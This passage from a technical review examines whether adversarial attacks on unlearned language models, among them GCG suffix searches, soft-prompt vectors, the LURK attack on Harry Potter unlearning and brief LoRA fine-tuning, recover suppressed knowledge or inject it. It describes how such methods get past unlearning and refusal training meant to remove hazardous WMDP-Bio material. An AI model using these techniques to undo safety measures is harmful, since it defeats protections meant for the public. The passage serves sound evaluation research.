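| Search questions | The string fits the test questions, or others with the same patterns | Test on other questions, and measure how far the patterns alone would get |
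| Reference model | The search copies the activations or predictions of a model that has the answer | Repeat the search with a reference model that never learned the answer |
| Judge | Someone with the answer key keeps the strings or replies that match it | Fix the string before scoring it, and count every try |

The most direct source of the answer would be the search's target text. If the suffix is optimised to produce the godfather's name, a correct reply shows only that the search worked. Yuan and colleagues took this risk by using forgotten answers as targets, although they also tested their suffixes on other subjects.

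Search questions can leak answers in less obvious ways. A question about what the godfather gave the hero for his birthday might mention the godfather by name. The string could then make the model more likely to produce that name when it is tested on who the godfather is. Removing duplicate questions wouldn't catch this, because the two questions have different answers.

The risk that a reference model introduces the answer is greatest when the search compares its activations with the attacked model's on the test questions. The reference model's activations on the godfather question may encode the name, and the search favours tokens that make the attacked model reproduce those activations. A neutral target such as "Sure, here is" doesn't prevent this.

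Whoever judges the results can add information after the search has finished by choosing which one to report. Suppose a researcher makes 24 prefixes, each of which leaves the model guessing at random on WMDP-Bio, and reports only the best score. That score will typically be about 27% instead of 25%. Choosing one prefix out of 24 can add at most $\log_2 24$, or 4.6 bits, so it can't explain a gain of 24 points. This kind of selection can mislead much more in a test with a single question, where one lucky reply among many looks like complete success.

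If a correct answer came by none of these routes, it came from the attacked model or from a guess. Premise 5 still has to be addressed, because a control model might guess just as well.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack can add. They suggest counting the bits available to the attacker, but acknowledge that such measures are rough. String length alone would be a poor measure, because 24 tokens fitted to all 1,273 answers are far more suspect than 100 tokens fitted to six.

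### Did a prefix carry answers from one model to another?

Feng and colleagues also tested for injection directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it had largely memorised them. They then used seven of the questions to search for a prefix on this fine-tuned model. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

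That is about 177 more correct answers, at most seven of which can come from the seven search questions. Feng and colleagues conclude that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set directly into a model. That knowledge would come from the reference model, which had the answers and was the model the search ran on.

Another explanation is that a small model may have more knowledge of biology than the 39.9% score reflects, but handle the multiple-choice format badly. It might choose A too often, for instance, or fail to connect a letter with the option beside it. The search rewarded prefixes that led to the correct letter on seven questions, and a prefix could do that by making the model compare the options properly. The extra correct answers would then have come from the base model's own weights, so the prefix would have brought out knowledge rather than supplied it.

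A control prefix could help separate these explanations, but Feng and colleagues don't report one. They could have run the same search, with the same seven questions, on the base model before any overfitting. If the resulting prefix also raised accuracy to about 54%, the overfitted model's memorised answers would have contributed little or nothing.

A scrambled answer key would be an even better test. The researchers would overfit a second copy of the model to randomly chosen answers, use that copy to search for a prefix in the same way, and give the prefix to the base model. The base model's weights contain no information about the scrambled key, so if agreement with it rose from 25% to, say, 39%, the prefix must have supplied answers, whereas no change would mean it had supplied none.

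A prefix raised the base model's score by 14 points, although that model had never undergone unlearning. Even if formatting explains the increase, it strengthens the suspicion that some of the 24-point gain Łucki and colleagues report reflects better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge. Adding their prefix to the original Zephyr-7B would have helped to separate the two, but they give no score for that combination.

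Other evidence from Feng and colleagues suggests that sets of multiple-choice questions contain usable patterns. They wrote 2,000 such questions about the invented authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on between 100 and 500 of them. Its accuracy improved significantly on the remaining questions, which were about other invented people. The model can't have known anything about these people, so it must have learned something about how the questions were written. This shows that the patterns exist, but because fine-tuning changes the weights, it doesn't prove that a prefix can exploit them.

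### Answer letters and written answers

One WMDP question asks which animal a study used as its model of chronic kidney failure: pigs, goats, rats or mice. A researcher can score the model's answer in at least two ways. Letter scoring takes the most probable letter when the model sees all four options. In text scoring, the model sees only the question $q$, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the answers themselves:

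$$\arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|a|} \log P(a \mid q)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|a|$ prevents long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. Letter scoring tests whether the model can identify the correct option, while text scoring is closer to testing whether it would give that answer without a list of options.

When Feng and colleagues applied the modified GCG attack to WMDP-Bio, the model scored 53.9% when it answered by letter but only 26.3% when it wrote out its answers. They conclude that the attack may improve only multiple-choice performance, and so make the model seem to know more than it does.

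How serious this is depends on what the 26.3% measures. The paper describes it in one place as the accuracy of freely written answers, but in another the comparison is with text scoring. If it is text scoring, guessing would get about 25%, so the attack would have recovered almost nothing. If the model wrote its answers freely, lucky guesses would be much rarer, and 26.3% would be a fair amount of correct information. Feng and colleagues describe the improvement as small, which fits text scoring better.

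If the prefix contained a hidden list of letters, we would expect a low score for written answers. But we would expect the same if the model had real but partial knowledge, enough to recognise "rats" among four options but not enough to produce it. The search also rewarded correct letters, so it would not be surprising if the prefix restored only the ability to choose among options. The gap between the scores limits what we can say the attack recovered, but we can't use it to determine whether the answers came from the string.

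### Comparing the length of the string with the length of the output

One way to rule out injection is to make the string too short to contain what comes out. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turn this idea into a definition of memorisation. They object to an earlier definition, under which a model has memorised a text if any prompt makes it output that text, because the prompt could simply contain the text and an instruction to repeat it. They therefore look for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes model $M$ output text $y$ exactly, and define the adversarial compression ratio as

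$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

with both lengths in tokens. A text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1, meaning that the prompt is shorter than the text.

In one example, a request to Llama-2-7B-Chat for a famous quote, with two tokens found by search added, produced a line that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". If the whole line takes 24 tokens, the ratio is 24/2, or 12. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about a billion combinations, or 30 bits. That is enough to pick one line out of a very long list, but far too little to spell out 24 arbitrary tokens, which would take about 360 bits. The line must therefore have been in the weights, even though it was the target of the search.

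The search for the shortest prompt starts with five random tokens and runs GCG. The program tries again with one fewer token if GCG succeeds, or five more if GCG fails. On Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public training data, this search found compressing prompts for 47% of a set of famous quotes. It also found them for some Wikipedia sentences from the training data, usually ones with stock phrasing that appears in many places online.

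Schwarzschild and colleagues checked for false positives with 100 random sequences of 3 to 17 tokens, and none had a ratio above 1. This result was almost certain whatever the model had learned. There are tens of thousands of times as many 17-token sequences as 16-token ones, so hardly any random sequence can have a shorter prompt of its own.

In a more informative check, they took sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training and found no compressing prompt for any of them. Compression would have been possible in principle, because ordinary prose is predictable. If a model needed only four bits per token to specify an unfamiliar 24-token sentence, a perfect code could fit it into seven tokens, a ratio above 3. GCG never managed this, which suggests that current searches don't inject information efficiently enough to produce false positives. A much better search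 might, and the threshold would then have to rise. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention that far fewer texts would already count as memorised if each ratio were compared with that of an ordinary text compressor.

A high ratio of output length to prompt length doesn't always mean the model has memorised the output. For example, a prompt can tell a model to count from 1 to 1,000. The output is far longer than the prompt, but the model can generate it from a rule.

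### What the ratio finds after unlearning

Schwarzschild and colleagues first tested the ratio in a case where the model could not have forgotten anything. They left the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat unchanged and added a standing instruction not to give famous quotes. The model then refused to give a quote, but it gave that same quote when prompted with tokens found by a new search. The average ratio over five quotes was well above 1 both with and without the instruction.

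They also taught Phi-1.5 the TOFU facts, then used gradient ascent to remove 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, yet a considerable share of them still had ratios above 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't report ratios for Phi-1.5 before it was taught the facts, which would have been an ideal control. If the same answers had ratios above 1 there too, the ratios would reflect stock wording, not memory.

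On the "Who's Harry Potter" model, they report that an attack could elicit 57% of the Harry Potter responses from the original Llama-2 and 50% after unlearning. They write that this attack used affirmative targets with no information about the true answer, which would mean the target could not have supplied it. However, the chart they refer to is labelled as the share of compressible texts, and the compression search uses the true text as its target. Unlearning made little difference either way, but if the percentages come from the compression search, the case for retention depends on the strings being short, not on the target being neutral.

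The same model also answered questions about Harry Potter correctly in Russian. Those prompts did not come from a search, so a search could not have inserted the answers into them.

A low ratio is much harder to interpret than a high one. GCG can miss the shortest working prompt, so the length it finds is only an upper limit on the minimum. The ratio also measures memory for exact wording. When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotes, the share that counted as memorised by Pythia-1.4B fell from 47% to 11%, though the ideas were the same. Isolated facts are also at a disadvantage because they are short. If the godfather's name has four tokens and the shortest working prompt has five, the ratio is 0.8, however well the model has retained the fact.

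Unlearning can also lower the ratio without removing the knowledge. On a sample of WMDP-Bio answers, Feng and colleagues measured a median ratio of 2.50 for the original Zephyr-7B and 1.25 for an RMU version. Yet accuracy returned to the original level when Łucki and colleagues cancelled RMU's change to the activations, so the ratio had halved because the answers were harder to elicit.

The choice of task can reverse the result. Feng and colleagues found that both RMU and NPO made correct letter answers harder to force than in the original model. Correct written answers became harder to force after RMU but easier after NPO. They recommend using the ratio as a one-way test, in which unlearning has failed if a text still counts as memorised, but the result is inconclusive if it doesn't.

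### Vectors in place of tokens

The string doesn't have to consist of tokens. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, the attack places extra vectors after the question and adjusts them directly. If $e^t$ is the set of added vectors at step $t$, $x$ the question and $y$ the target, each step computes

$$e^{t+1} = e^t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x, e^t, y)\right)$$

so every number in the vectors moves by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the vectors can take any value, the search avoids GCG's problem of jumping from one token to another.

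This freedom gives more reason to suspect injection. An embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each, one vector can hold about 65,000 bits, compared with 15 for an ordinary token. With so much room, the vectors might produce facts that the model never learned. They almost certainly could if the target contained the fact, since ordinary tokens can already force the model to output a 15-digit number.

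The researchers prevented the optimised string from supplying the answer by keeping the answer out of the optimisation target. For 55 questions about Harry Potter, they used affirmative targets and checked by hand that none revealed the answer. For TOFU, the target was always "Sure, the answer is". A gradient computed from that phrase can favour one invented author's profession over another's only if the model itself supplies the connection. Otherwise, the search has no answer to encode in the vectors, however large they are.

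The judge is more of a concern. The study measures cumulative success, which counts a question as answered if the correct answer appears in at least one of many replies:

$$\text{CU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if any reply to question $i$ contains the answer and 0 otherwise. The reason given for counting any correct reply is that sensitive information shouldn't leak even after repeated attempts. This is a sensible security standard but a lenient test of knowledge. If a model named the right character by luck in 3% of replies, and the replies were independent, it would succeed on about 95% of questions within 100 tries.

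The study found that sampling 100 replies from the unlearned model, with no added vectors, could also be a strong attack once the researchers had tuned how random the sampling was. Those answers can't have been injected through the prompt, but they might have been lucky guesses. To find out, the researchers would need to give a control model the same number of tries.

### Searching for facts in a random network

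If a search can get "facts" out of a network that has learned nothing, some of its successes on a trained model must also be suspect. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested this on BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, using the same benchmark as AutoPrompt. A typical item is a sentence about where Dante was born, with the place left blank.

They first introduced OptiPrompt, which optimises vectors instead of searching for tokens as AutoPrompt does. For each type of fact, such as place of birth, it learned one set of vectors from 800 examples with known answers. With these vectors, BERT's top answer was correct for 48.6% of the test facts, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt's strings. The gain of 6.4 percentage points may mean that BERT had stored more of the facts than earlier work had shown.

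Zhong and colleagues found that they could predict some of the test facts from the examples alone, without any language model, even though the two sets didn't overlap. Researchers had generally assumed that keeping the sets separate would prevent this, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help predict where John Donne was born. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of fact got 17.3% right, and a simple classifier that also looked at the words in each name got 24.6%.

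Some types of fact were especially easy to predict. When the question was which continent a place belongs to, the answer was Antarctica 72% of the time. The classifier reached 59.6% on membership of organisations, apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. It reached 62.0% on manufacturers, because a product name such as "Chevrolet Impala" includes the answer.

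To test whether a searched prompt could exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran the searches on two altered versions of BERT. One had entirely random weights, and the other kept its trained weights but had random input embeddings, so it had no usable representations of the words. They report that a good search could recover a non-trivial number of "facts" even from the fully random network. On the model with random embeddings, both OptiPrompt's vectors and AutoPrompt's ordinary tokens produced some correct answers, so the problem isn't confined to continuous prompts.

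The possibility that the optimised string supplies the answer undermines the claim by Shin and colleagues that prompting gives a lower bound on what a model knows. They tested their prompts on separate facts, but this isn't enough, because a prompt can still encode regularities that the search questions share with the test questions. It needs to convey only a rule such as "football means FIFA".

Zhong and colleagues divide the test into easy facts, which the random controls also got right, and hard facts, which the controls got wrong. Correct answers on the hard facts are less likely to have come from the search. OptiPrompt beat the earlier methods on both sets, so it seems to be better both at learning from the examples and at bringing out what BERT knows.

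A random network is an incomplete control, however. Zhong and colleagues note that it is harder to optimise, so it may understate what the search can learn from its examples. To get a better estimate, they also retrained a randomly initialised BERT on the examples. In a test of unlearning, a random network also couldn't read the questions, so the control might miss patterns that a string can exploit only in a model that understands English.

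A control model would avoid this problem because it can read the questions. Running the same search on it would show which of the forgotten facts are easy in Zhong and colleagues' sense. Correct answers from the unlearned model about the remaining facts would be stronger evidence that it had kept what its developers tried to remove.

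## What does the Harry Potter experiment show about retained knowledge?

The published experiment closest to the example of the hero's godfather is To and Le's, which extracted details of the Harry Potter books from unlearned models. Their method, LURK (Latent Unlearned Knowledge), adapts GCG to search for suffixes that make an unlearned model mention something specific to the books. It needs no list of correct answers, which makes it easy to apply but also affects what its results mean.

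### How LURK works

To and Le tried to remove the Harry Potter series from four open models: OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. Their forget set of 3.1 million tokens included the books and discussions and blog posts about them. Two of their four unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, left the models unable to write coherent text. They report attack results only for the other two, "Who's Harry Potter" and task vectors.

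The 251 test prompts were 250 unfinished passages from a set of 300 by Eldan and Russinovich, plus the question "Who is Harry Potter?" For each prompt, To and Le ran a separate search for a suffix that would make the model begin its reply with "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is". They chose this target because they thought GCG's usual one, which restates the request, restricted the reply too much.

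After each step of the search, the model writes a reply. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, acts as judge and checks the reply for names or terms that are specific to the books and do not appear in the prompt. The search stops when the judge finds one, or after 200 steps. OpenAI's o3-mini then verifies the judge's finding.

The search tests 24 candidates per step, so 200 steps need at most 4,800 exact tests, about 2% of the number Zou and colleagues used with GCG. None of the replies that To and Le print opens with the target, so the search may often have stopped before reaching it.

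### The leakage rates

The leakage rate is the share of prompts for which the judge found at least one reference:

| Model | Original, not attacked | Unlearning method | Unlearned, before attack | Unlearned, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0% | "Who's Harry Potter" | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0% | Task vector | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7% | "Who's Harry Potter" | 0.0% | 8.4% |
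| Llama-2-7B | 32.7% | Task vector | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | "Who's Harry Potter" | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | Task vector | 29.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6% | "Who's Harry Potter" | 22.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6% | Task vector | 45.8% | 84.9% |

The 0.04% is probably a misprint, since a single prompt out of 251 would be 0.4%.

To and Le suggest that larger models leak more because their extra capacity lets them hide the content instead of forgetting it. A simpler explanation is that the larger models had more to leak, since they also mentioned the books far more often before unlearning. Task vectors also badly damaged the two smaller models, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14 to 1,482 for OPT-2.7B and from 12 to 1,867 for Llama-2-7B. A model this damaged may fail to name a character simply because it can barely write a sentence.

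The task-vector results for Llama-2-13B have another problem. To and Le also report the model's perplexity, its average accuracy on nine benchmarks, and a score for how well it has forgotten the books, and all three match the original model's to the last digit. If the subtraction had barely changed the model, it should have mentioned the books for about 69.7% of prompts before the attack, not 29.1%. One set of figures is probably wrong, so the 79.7% figure is not a safe basis for conclusions.

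On Llama-3.1-8B, the task-vector model looked almost perfectly unlearned according to the same forgetting score, which compares a model with ICLM-7B, a model pretrained without the books. Yet the task-vector model mentioned the books for 45.8% of prompts even without a suffix, so the score missed a great deal that was already visible in ordinary replies.

### Scores above the original model's

Under attack, both unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B mentioned the Harry Potter books more often than the original model did without an attack. The gaps of 13 and 30 percentage points are too large to be due to chance. Neither unlearning method is meant to add knowledge of the books, so much of the excess probably comes from the test.

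The suffixes did not necessarily insert the references. The original model might also have scored higher with a suffix, because a model can respond to a prompt such as an unfinished story without naming anything from the books. The original OPT-2.7B, for example, produced no references, but its "Who's Harry Potter" version produced them for 13 prompts under attack. An original model's ordinary replies therefore don't show everything it could say about the books.

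We need to compare an attacked unlearned model with an attacked original, but To and Le don't report an attack on any of the originals. They also don't report one on ICLM-7B, which they used only for the forgetting score.

### What the target could supply

An answer can enter a string in several ways. The reference model is the easiest source to rule out, because LURK computes its gradients only on the unlearned model and doesn't copy the activations of a model with knowledge of the books.

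The target text is a more serious problem because it names Harry Potter and calls him a wizard. The judge's instructions, which To and Le included in a preprint, tell it to ignore names in the prompt, but not names in the target. In one worked example, the prompt is about things that someone must find and destroy, and the instructions count both "Harry Potter" and "J.K. Rowling" in the sample reply as references.

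If the search succeeds and a model that was never trained on text about the series opens with "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is", the judge should record a leak for any prompt that doesn't contain his name. Even a partly successful search could make the name more likely to appear somewhere in such a model's reply.

Some models had low leak rates, so the target and judge don't automatically produce high ones. The "Who's Harry Potter" version of Llama-2-7B wrote normally, with a perplexity close to the original's, but leaked on only 8.4% of prompts with the same target and judge. We don't know how many of the leaks on the larger models consisted only of "Harry Potter". Recounting the leaks while ignoring any name that appears in the target would show how much such cases affect the rates.

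The suffix is optimised for the target "Harry Potter is", which contains no names of other characters, creatures or places, and so no information about who guards the wizards' prison.

### Up to 200 chances to mention the books

The judge can recognize references to the books, and the search stops at the first reply in which it finds one, so the search selects one reply from as many as 200. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of containing a reference, the chance of at least one in 200 replies would be 87%, even if the suffixes had no effect.

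The "before" scores seem to rest on far fewer replies. To and Le don't say how many they used, but apart from the 0.04%, every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 251. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, "Who's Harry Potter" went from 57 prompts to 169. We would expect this if each prompt got one verdict, though that verdict could cover several replies.

If the same 57 prompts leaked under attack, 112 of the other 194 leaked for the first time. With 200 independent tries, a 0.4% chance of a leak per reply would be enough to produce that increase.

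The steps of a real search aren't independent. Each step changes one token of the suffix, so successive replies may be very similar, and 200 replies may provide far fewer than 200 independent chances. The search also pushes the model towards talking about a famous wizard, which could make a reference more likely as it goes on. The 0.4% therefore shows that repeated tries could turn an effect this small into a large one, but it isn't an estimate of the true rate.

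Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the effect of repeated tries without any suffix. They generated 200 replies to each TOFU question about the invented authors, and included a control model. If $c$ of the $n$ replies leak the answer, the chance that a random selection of $k$ replies includes a leak is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one reply in a set of 200 leaks the answer, a single reply drawn from the set has a 0.5% chance of being the leaking one, and a selection of 128 has a 64% chance of including it. A language model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The control model's average score rose from 16.9% for one reply to 62.2% for the best of 128, although it had no forgotten facts to reveal. Some of the score may come from errors by the judging model, which are also more likely to occur in 128 replies than in one.

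In another test, a control model had to give the new number of a bus route in Poland that used to be route 666. Its most probable reply was nonsense, but one of 64 sampled replies gave the correct number, 669, which differs from the old number in the question only in the last digit.

The effect of repeated tries depends on how randomly the program picks each token. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the choice to the most probable tokens, more tries made little difference on TOFU. To and Le don't state their sampling settings, so we can't estimate how much repeated tries added to their rates.

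The judge can also make mistakes. In a test on 50 questions, GPT-4o mini found every real reference, but about a quarter of the references it reported were false. Adding the o3-mini check removed these errors. To and Le don't say whether a search resumes after o3-mini rejects a finding. If it doesn't, false alarms would end some searches early and make the leakage rate too low.

### References and correct answers

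LURK counts references to the books, whether or not they answer the question. These are some of the replies that To and Le print from models under attack:

| Subject of the prompt | Reply | Is it correct? | Could the prompt or target have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four houses at Hogwarts | A school in the Harry Potter series by J.K. Rowling | True, but names no houses | "Harry Potter" yes, "J.K. Rowling" no |
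| A potion that brings good fortune | "liquid luck" | Yes | Partly |
| Quidditch and its four balls | "Quaffles" | No, only one of the four is a Quaffle | No |
| Hagrid's giant spider | "Acromantula" | No, this is its species | No |
| The guards of Azkaban | Dementors | Yes | No |
| The Potions teacher | Professor Snape | Yes | No |

The reply "liquid luck" is weak evidence that the model remembered the books. It is correct, because "liquid luck" is the nickname of a potion called Felix Felicis, but the prompt already describes a potion that gives the drinker good fortune, and a model could produce the phrase by shortening that description. When Eldan and Russinovich asked GPT-4 for a generic replacement for "Felix Felicis", it produced "Fortune Elixir", which means much the same.

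"Acromantula" is the wrong answer, since the spider's name is Aragog, but it is much better evidence of retained knowledge than "liquid luck". Rowling invented the word, and it appears in neither the question nor the target. A model that had never seen it would be very unlikely to produce it, especially in reply to a question about a giant spider.

Repeated tries can explain a common name or a correctly guessed number, but not an invented word that fits the question, such as "Dementors". If a model with no knowledge of the word wrote it in one reply in a million, 200 independent tries would have only a 0.02% chance of producing it at least once.

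These two replies come from a separate test of 55 questions on Zephyr-7B, and To and Le don't print the model's replies to the same questions without a suffix. The unlearned model might have named the Dementors anyway. In that case, the reply would show that the model still had the knowledge, but not that unlearning had hidden it.

To and Le print what the unlearned "Who's Harry Potter" version of Llama-2-7B wrote in response to a passage about Quidditch, before and after the search for an adversarial suffix. Without the suffix, the model told a story about a wizard called Ember who fell off her broomstick. With the suffix, it described a game in which teams score with "Quaffles", but it said there were four Quaffles and four players to a team, while the books have one Quaffle and seven players. The model had kept a link between the sport and an invented word, but not an accurate account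 of the rules.

A suffix isn't always responsible for the reference it appears to reveal. To and Le also applied LURK to the novel *Dune* and printed two examples without giving leakage rates. In one, an attacked version of Zephyr-7B mentions Arrakis, the desert planet where the story takes place, but the model's reply before the attack already contained the words "the sands of Arrakis".

### What the evidence supports

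LURK provides good evidence that some of the unlearned models retained associations from the series. Words such as "Quaffle", "Acromantula" and "Dementor" were not in the prompts or the target, and they are unlikely to have appeared by chance. The models must have learned them in training, though not necessarily from the novels. A model can learn about Dementors from a fan website, and To and Le's forget set included discussions of the books.

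Tests without an optimised string support this conclusion for the original "Who's Harry Potter" version of Llama 2. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), the unlearned model correctly answered some of 103 selected questions about the series. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the model revealed the forgotten material when they reworded prompts by hand and used a chat format, but they give no success rate. According to *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), classifiers could often find the right answer in the model's activations even when its reply was wrong.

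The leakage rate doesn't measure how much knowledge a model retained, because a reply that names only J.K. Rowling counts the same as one that correctly describes a whole chapter. The rate also changes with the questions. The "Who's Harry Potter" version of Llama-2-7B leaked on 8.4% of the 251 prompts but on 38% of the 55 questions.

### A control run

To turn the leakage rate into a measure of retention, a researcher could run LURK on the original, the unlearned model and a control. All three would get the same prompts, target, judge and number of steps. If $a_o$, $a_u$ and $a_c$ are their leakage rates under attack, the share of the forgotten material that the unlearned model still shows is roughly

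$$\frac{a_u - a_c}{a_o - a_c}$$

The rate for "Who's Harry Potter" on Llama-3.1-8B was 67.3%. If the attacked original scored 90%, the share would be 55% with a control score of 40%, but only 24% with a control score of 60%. To and Le's data fit either possibility, because they don't report a rate for the attacked original or the control.

The TOFU results from Reisizadeh and colleagues include all three models, though without a suffix:

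| Model | One reply | Best of 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Control | 16.9% | 62.2% |

The 74.5% is only 12.3 points above the control's 62.2%, so it does not by itself show a near-total failure of unlearning. The formula gives a retained share of 31% for one reply and 47% for 128, so the estimate depends on the number of replies even with a control.

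A control can also show that an attack is useless as a test. Chen and colleagues attacked models by adding vectors optimised to make the model produce the complete answer. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors to produce answers from TOFU before it had seen any of the material, 2.95 after learning it, and 3.06 to 3.40 after unlearning. They found no statistically significant difference between these models, so success on an unlearned model was not evidence of retained knowledge. LURK may be a better test because its strings are much more limited than these vectors and its target doesn't contain the answers. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether forcing only the opening of a reply can recover specific forgotten passages.

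ICLM-7B would be a convenient control for LURK, but not an ideal one. It differs from the Llama and OPT models in other ways, and a model that wasn't trained on the books may have been trained on text about them. The benchmark *MUSE* (2024) puts the novels in its forget set and text from a Harry Potter fan wiki in its retain set, so a control for that task should be able to describe Dementors. To and Le's task needs a control trained on neither the novels nor discussions of them. The best comparison would be between two copies of one small model, trained identically except that only one is given this material.

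The run should also include 200 replies to each prompt with no suffix and another 200 with random suffixes. These controls would show how much of the leakage comes from repeated tries or from any added text. The judge should ignore every name in the target and score correct answers separately from references. For example, "Acromantula" would count as a reference to the books but not as the name of Hagrid's spider.

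## Which other tests can tell suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge?

A suffix search can succeed because the suffix itself supplies the fact, and it can fail on a model that still has the fact. Researchers can also train an unlearned model a little further, read or edit its activations, delete some of its weights, or compare it with a model that never had the knowledge. These tests can also give wrong results, though mostly in different ways.

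Łucki and colleagues set out what would count as failed unlearning. At least one method must recover significant accuracy, and it must either leave the weights alone or train on data with little or no information about the forgotten subject. If $K$ is the forgotten knowledge and $D$ is the training data, the condition on the data is

$$I(K; D) \approx 0$$

A model that answers hundreds of questions about $K$ after such training can't have learned the answers from $D$.

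### Brief fine-tuning on unrelated data

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, these settings give about a million trainable parameters, or 6% of the matrix. That is plenty to store new facts, so the test is valid only if the training data excludes the facts being tested.

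Three passes of training on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology, raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from under 30% to 61.6% for the RMU model, 52.7% for the NPO model and 57.0% for the model with only refusal training (DPO). The original model scored 64.4%. MMLU scores fell by less than two points.

After training on ten passages of text, the RMU model gave about 400 more correct answers. The training recovered 92% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 66% for NPO and 80% for DPO, in each case more than the optimised prefix had. All three models recovered fully after 1,000 retain-set examples, so NPO's lower recovery after ten doesn't show that it had erased the remaining knowledge.

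Training on five examples from the forget set gave scores of 62.4% for RMU, 47.4% for NPO and 57.3% for DPO. Feng and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 62.4% to training on retain-set examples. A retain-set result would be stronger evidence of suppressed knowledge, because forget-set text could contain some of the answers, although five examples could hardly contain hundreds of them.

Fine-tuning can give misleading results if the model learns how the test questions work. Phi-1.5 had never seen the invented authors in TOFU, yet it improved on held-out questions about them after Feng and colleagues trained it on other questions from the dataset. If the training questions had been a retain set and the held-out ones a forget set, an evaluator might have concluded that the model had kept facts it never knew.

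Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in the benchmark. They say the questions are about distinct people, but their set has ten questions for each of 200 authors. Unless they kept each author's questions together when they divided the set, some of the improvement could come from facts about the same person.

This problem affects some of Łucki and colleagues' results more than others. They trained the RMU model on ordinary passages, which can't have taught it the multiple-choice format. They trained the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from such passages, so some of the recovery in those two models could come from practice with the format.

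A control model would help, but the evaluator should compare the two models' scores after training, not how much each improves. Suppose a control with only ordinary knowledge of biology scores 40% both before and after the training. An RMU model starts at 30% because noise disrupts it, and rises to 40% when the training removes the noise. It has improved by ten points more than the control, but this isn't evidence of hazardous knowledge because both models finish with the same score.

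### When fine-tuning recovers too little

A relearning test can also miss retained knowledge because of the format of its training data. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions with NPO and another that had unlearned from full documents with RMU. They trained each model on retain-set material in each format separately. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning.

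An evaluator who doesn't know how a developer did the unlearning might therefore choose the wrong format and see little recovery. Trying both formats, with increasing numbers of examples, would reduce this risk. But it would also give the model more chances to learn patterns from the questions, so the control should get the same training.

In tests by Feng and colleagues, fine-tuning restored the original model's accuracy when the model chose a letter, but not when they compared the probabilities of the written answers. The difference was especially clear for NPO. Evaluators need both scores because recovery on one may not extend to the other.

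### Relearning some forgotten facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning in 2024 by training models on some of the unlearned facts and then asking about others. For a model that has unlearned a novel, the training questions might cover the hero's school and favourite sport, and the test question might be about his godfather's name. Relearning the first facts could make the name available again if unlearning only suppressed the subject as a whole, but it shouldn't if the name is absent from the weights.

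Łucki and colleagues report that RMU and two other unlearning methods failed this test, even when the relearned facts had no direct connection to the ones tested. This fits their finding that the knowledge was still in the weights.

Training on some of the forgotten material is likely to be a more sensitive test than training on the retain set because it acts on the forgotten subject directly. If unlearning taught a model to decline all questions about a novel, training on general English text might not undo that, but training on a few answers about the novel could. However, the training data is also more likely to leak information about the test.

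Facts from one novel are rarely independent. The hero's school, for instance, narrows down who his teachers could be. The birthdays of unrelated people would work better because one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. Even then, a model could learn patterns in the questions, so the experimenter would need to give a control model the same training.

### Decoding answers from activations

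Reading the activations avoids the risk of teaching the model anything, because it changes neither the weights nor the input. Łucki and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to the activations $h^{(l)}$ at each layer, and took the highest-scoring answer letter:

$$\arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \left(W_U h^{(l)}\right)_a$$

The researchers could decode correct answers from the original model at layer 19 of 32, and its best layer scored 66.2%. After unlearning, the best layer scored 31.8% with RMU and 38.6% with NPO. DPO scored 48.2% in the results table, although the text gives 56%. The researchers concluded that unlearning removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does.

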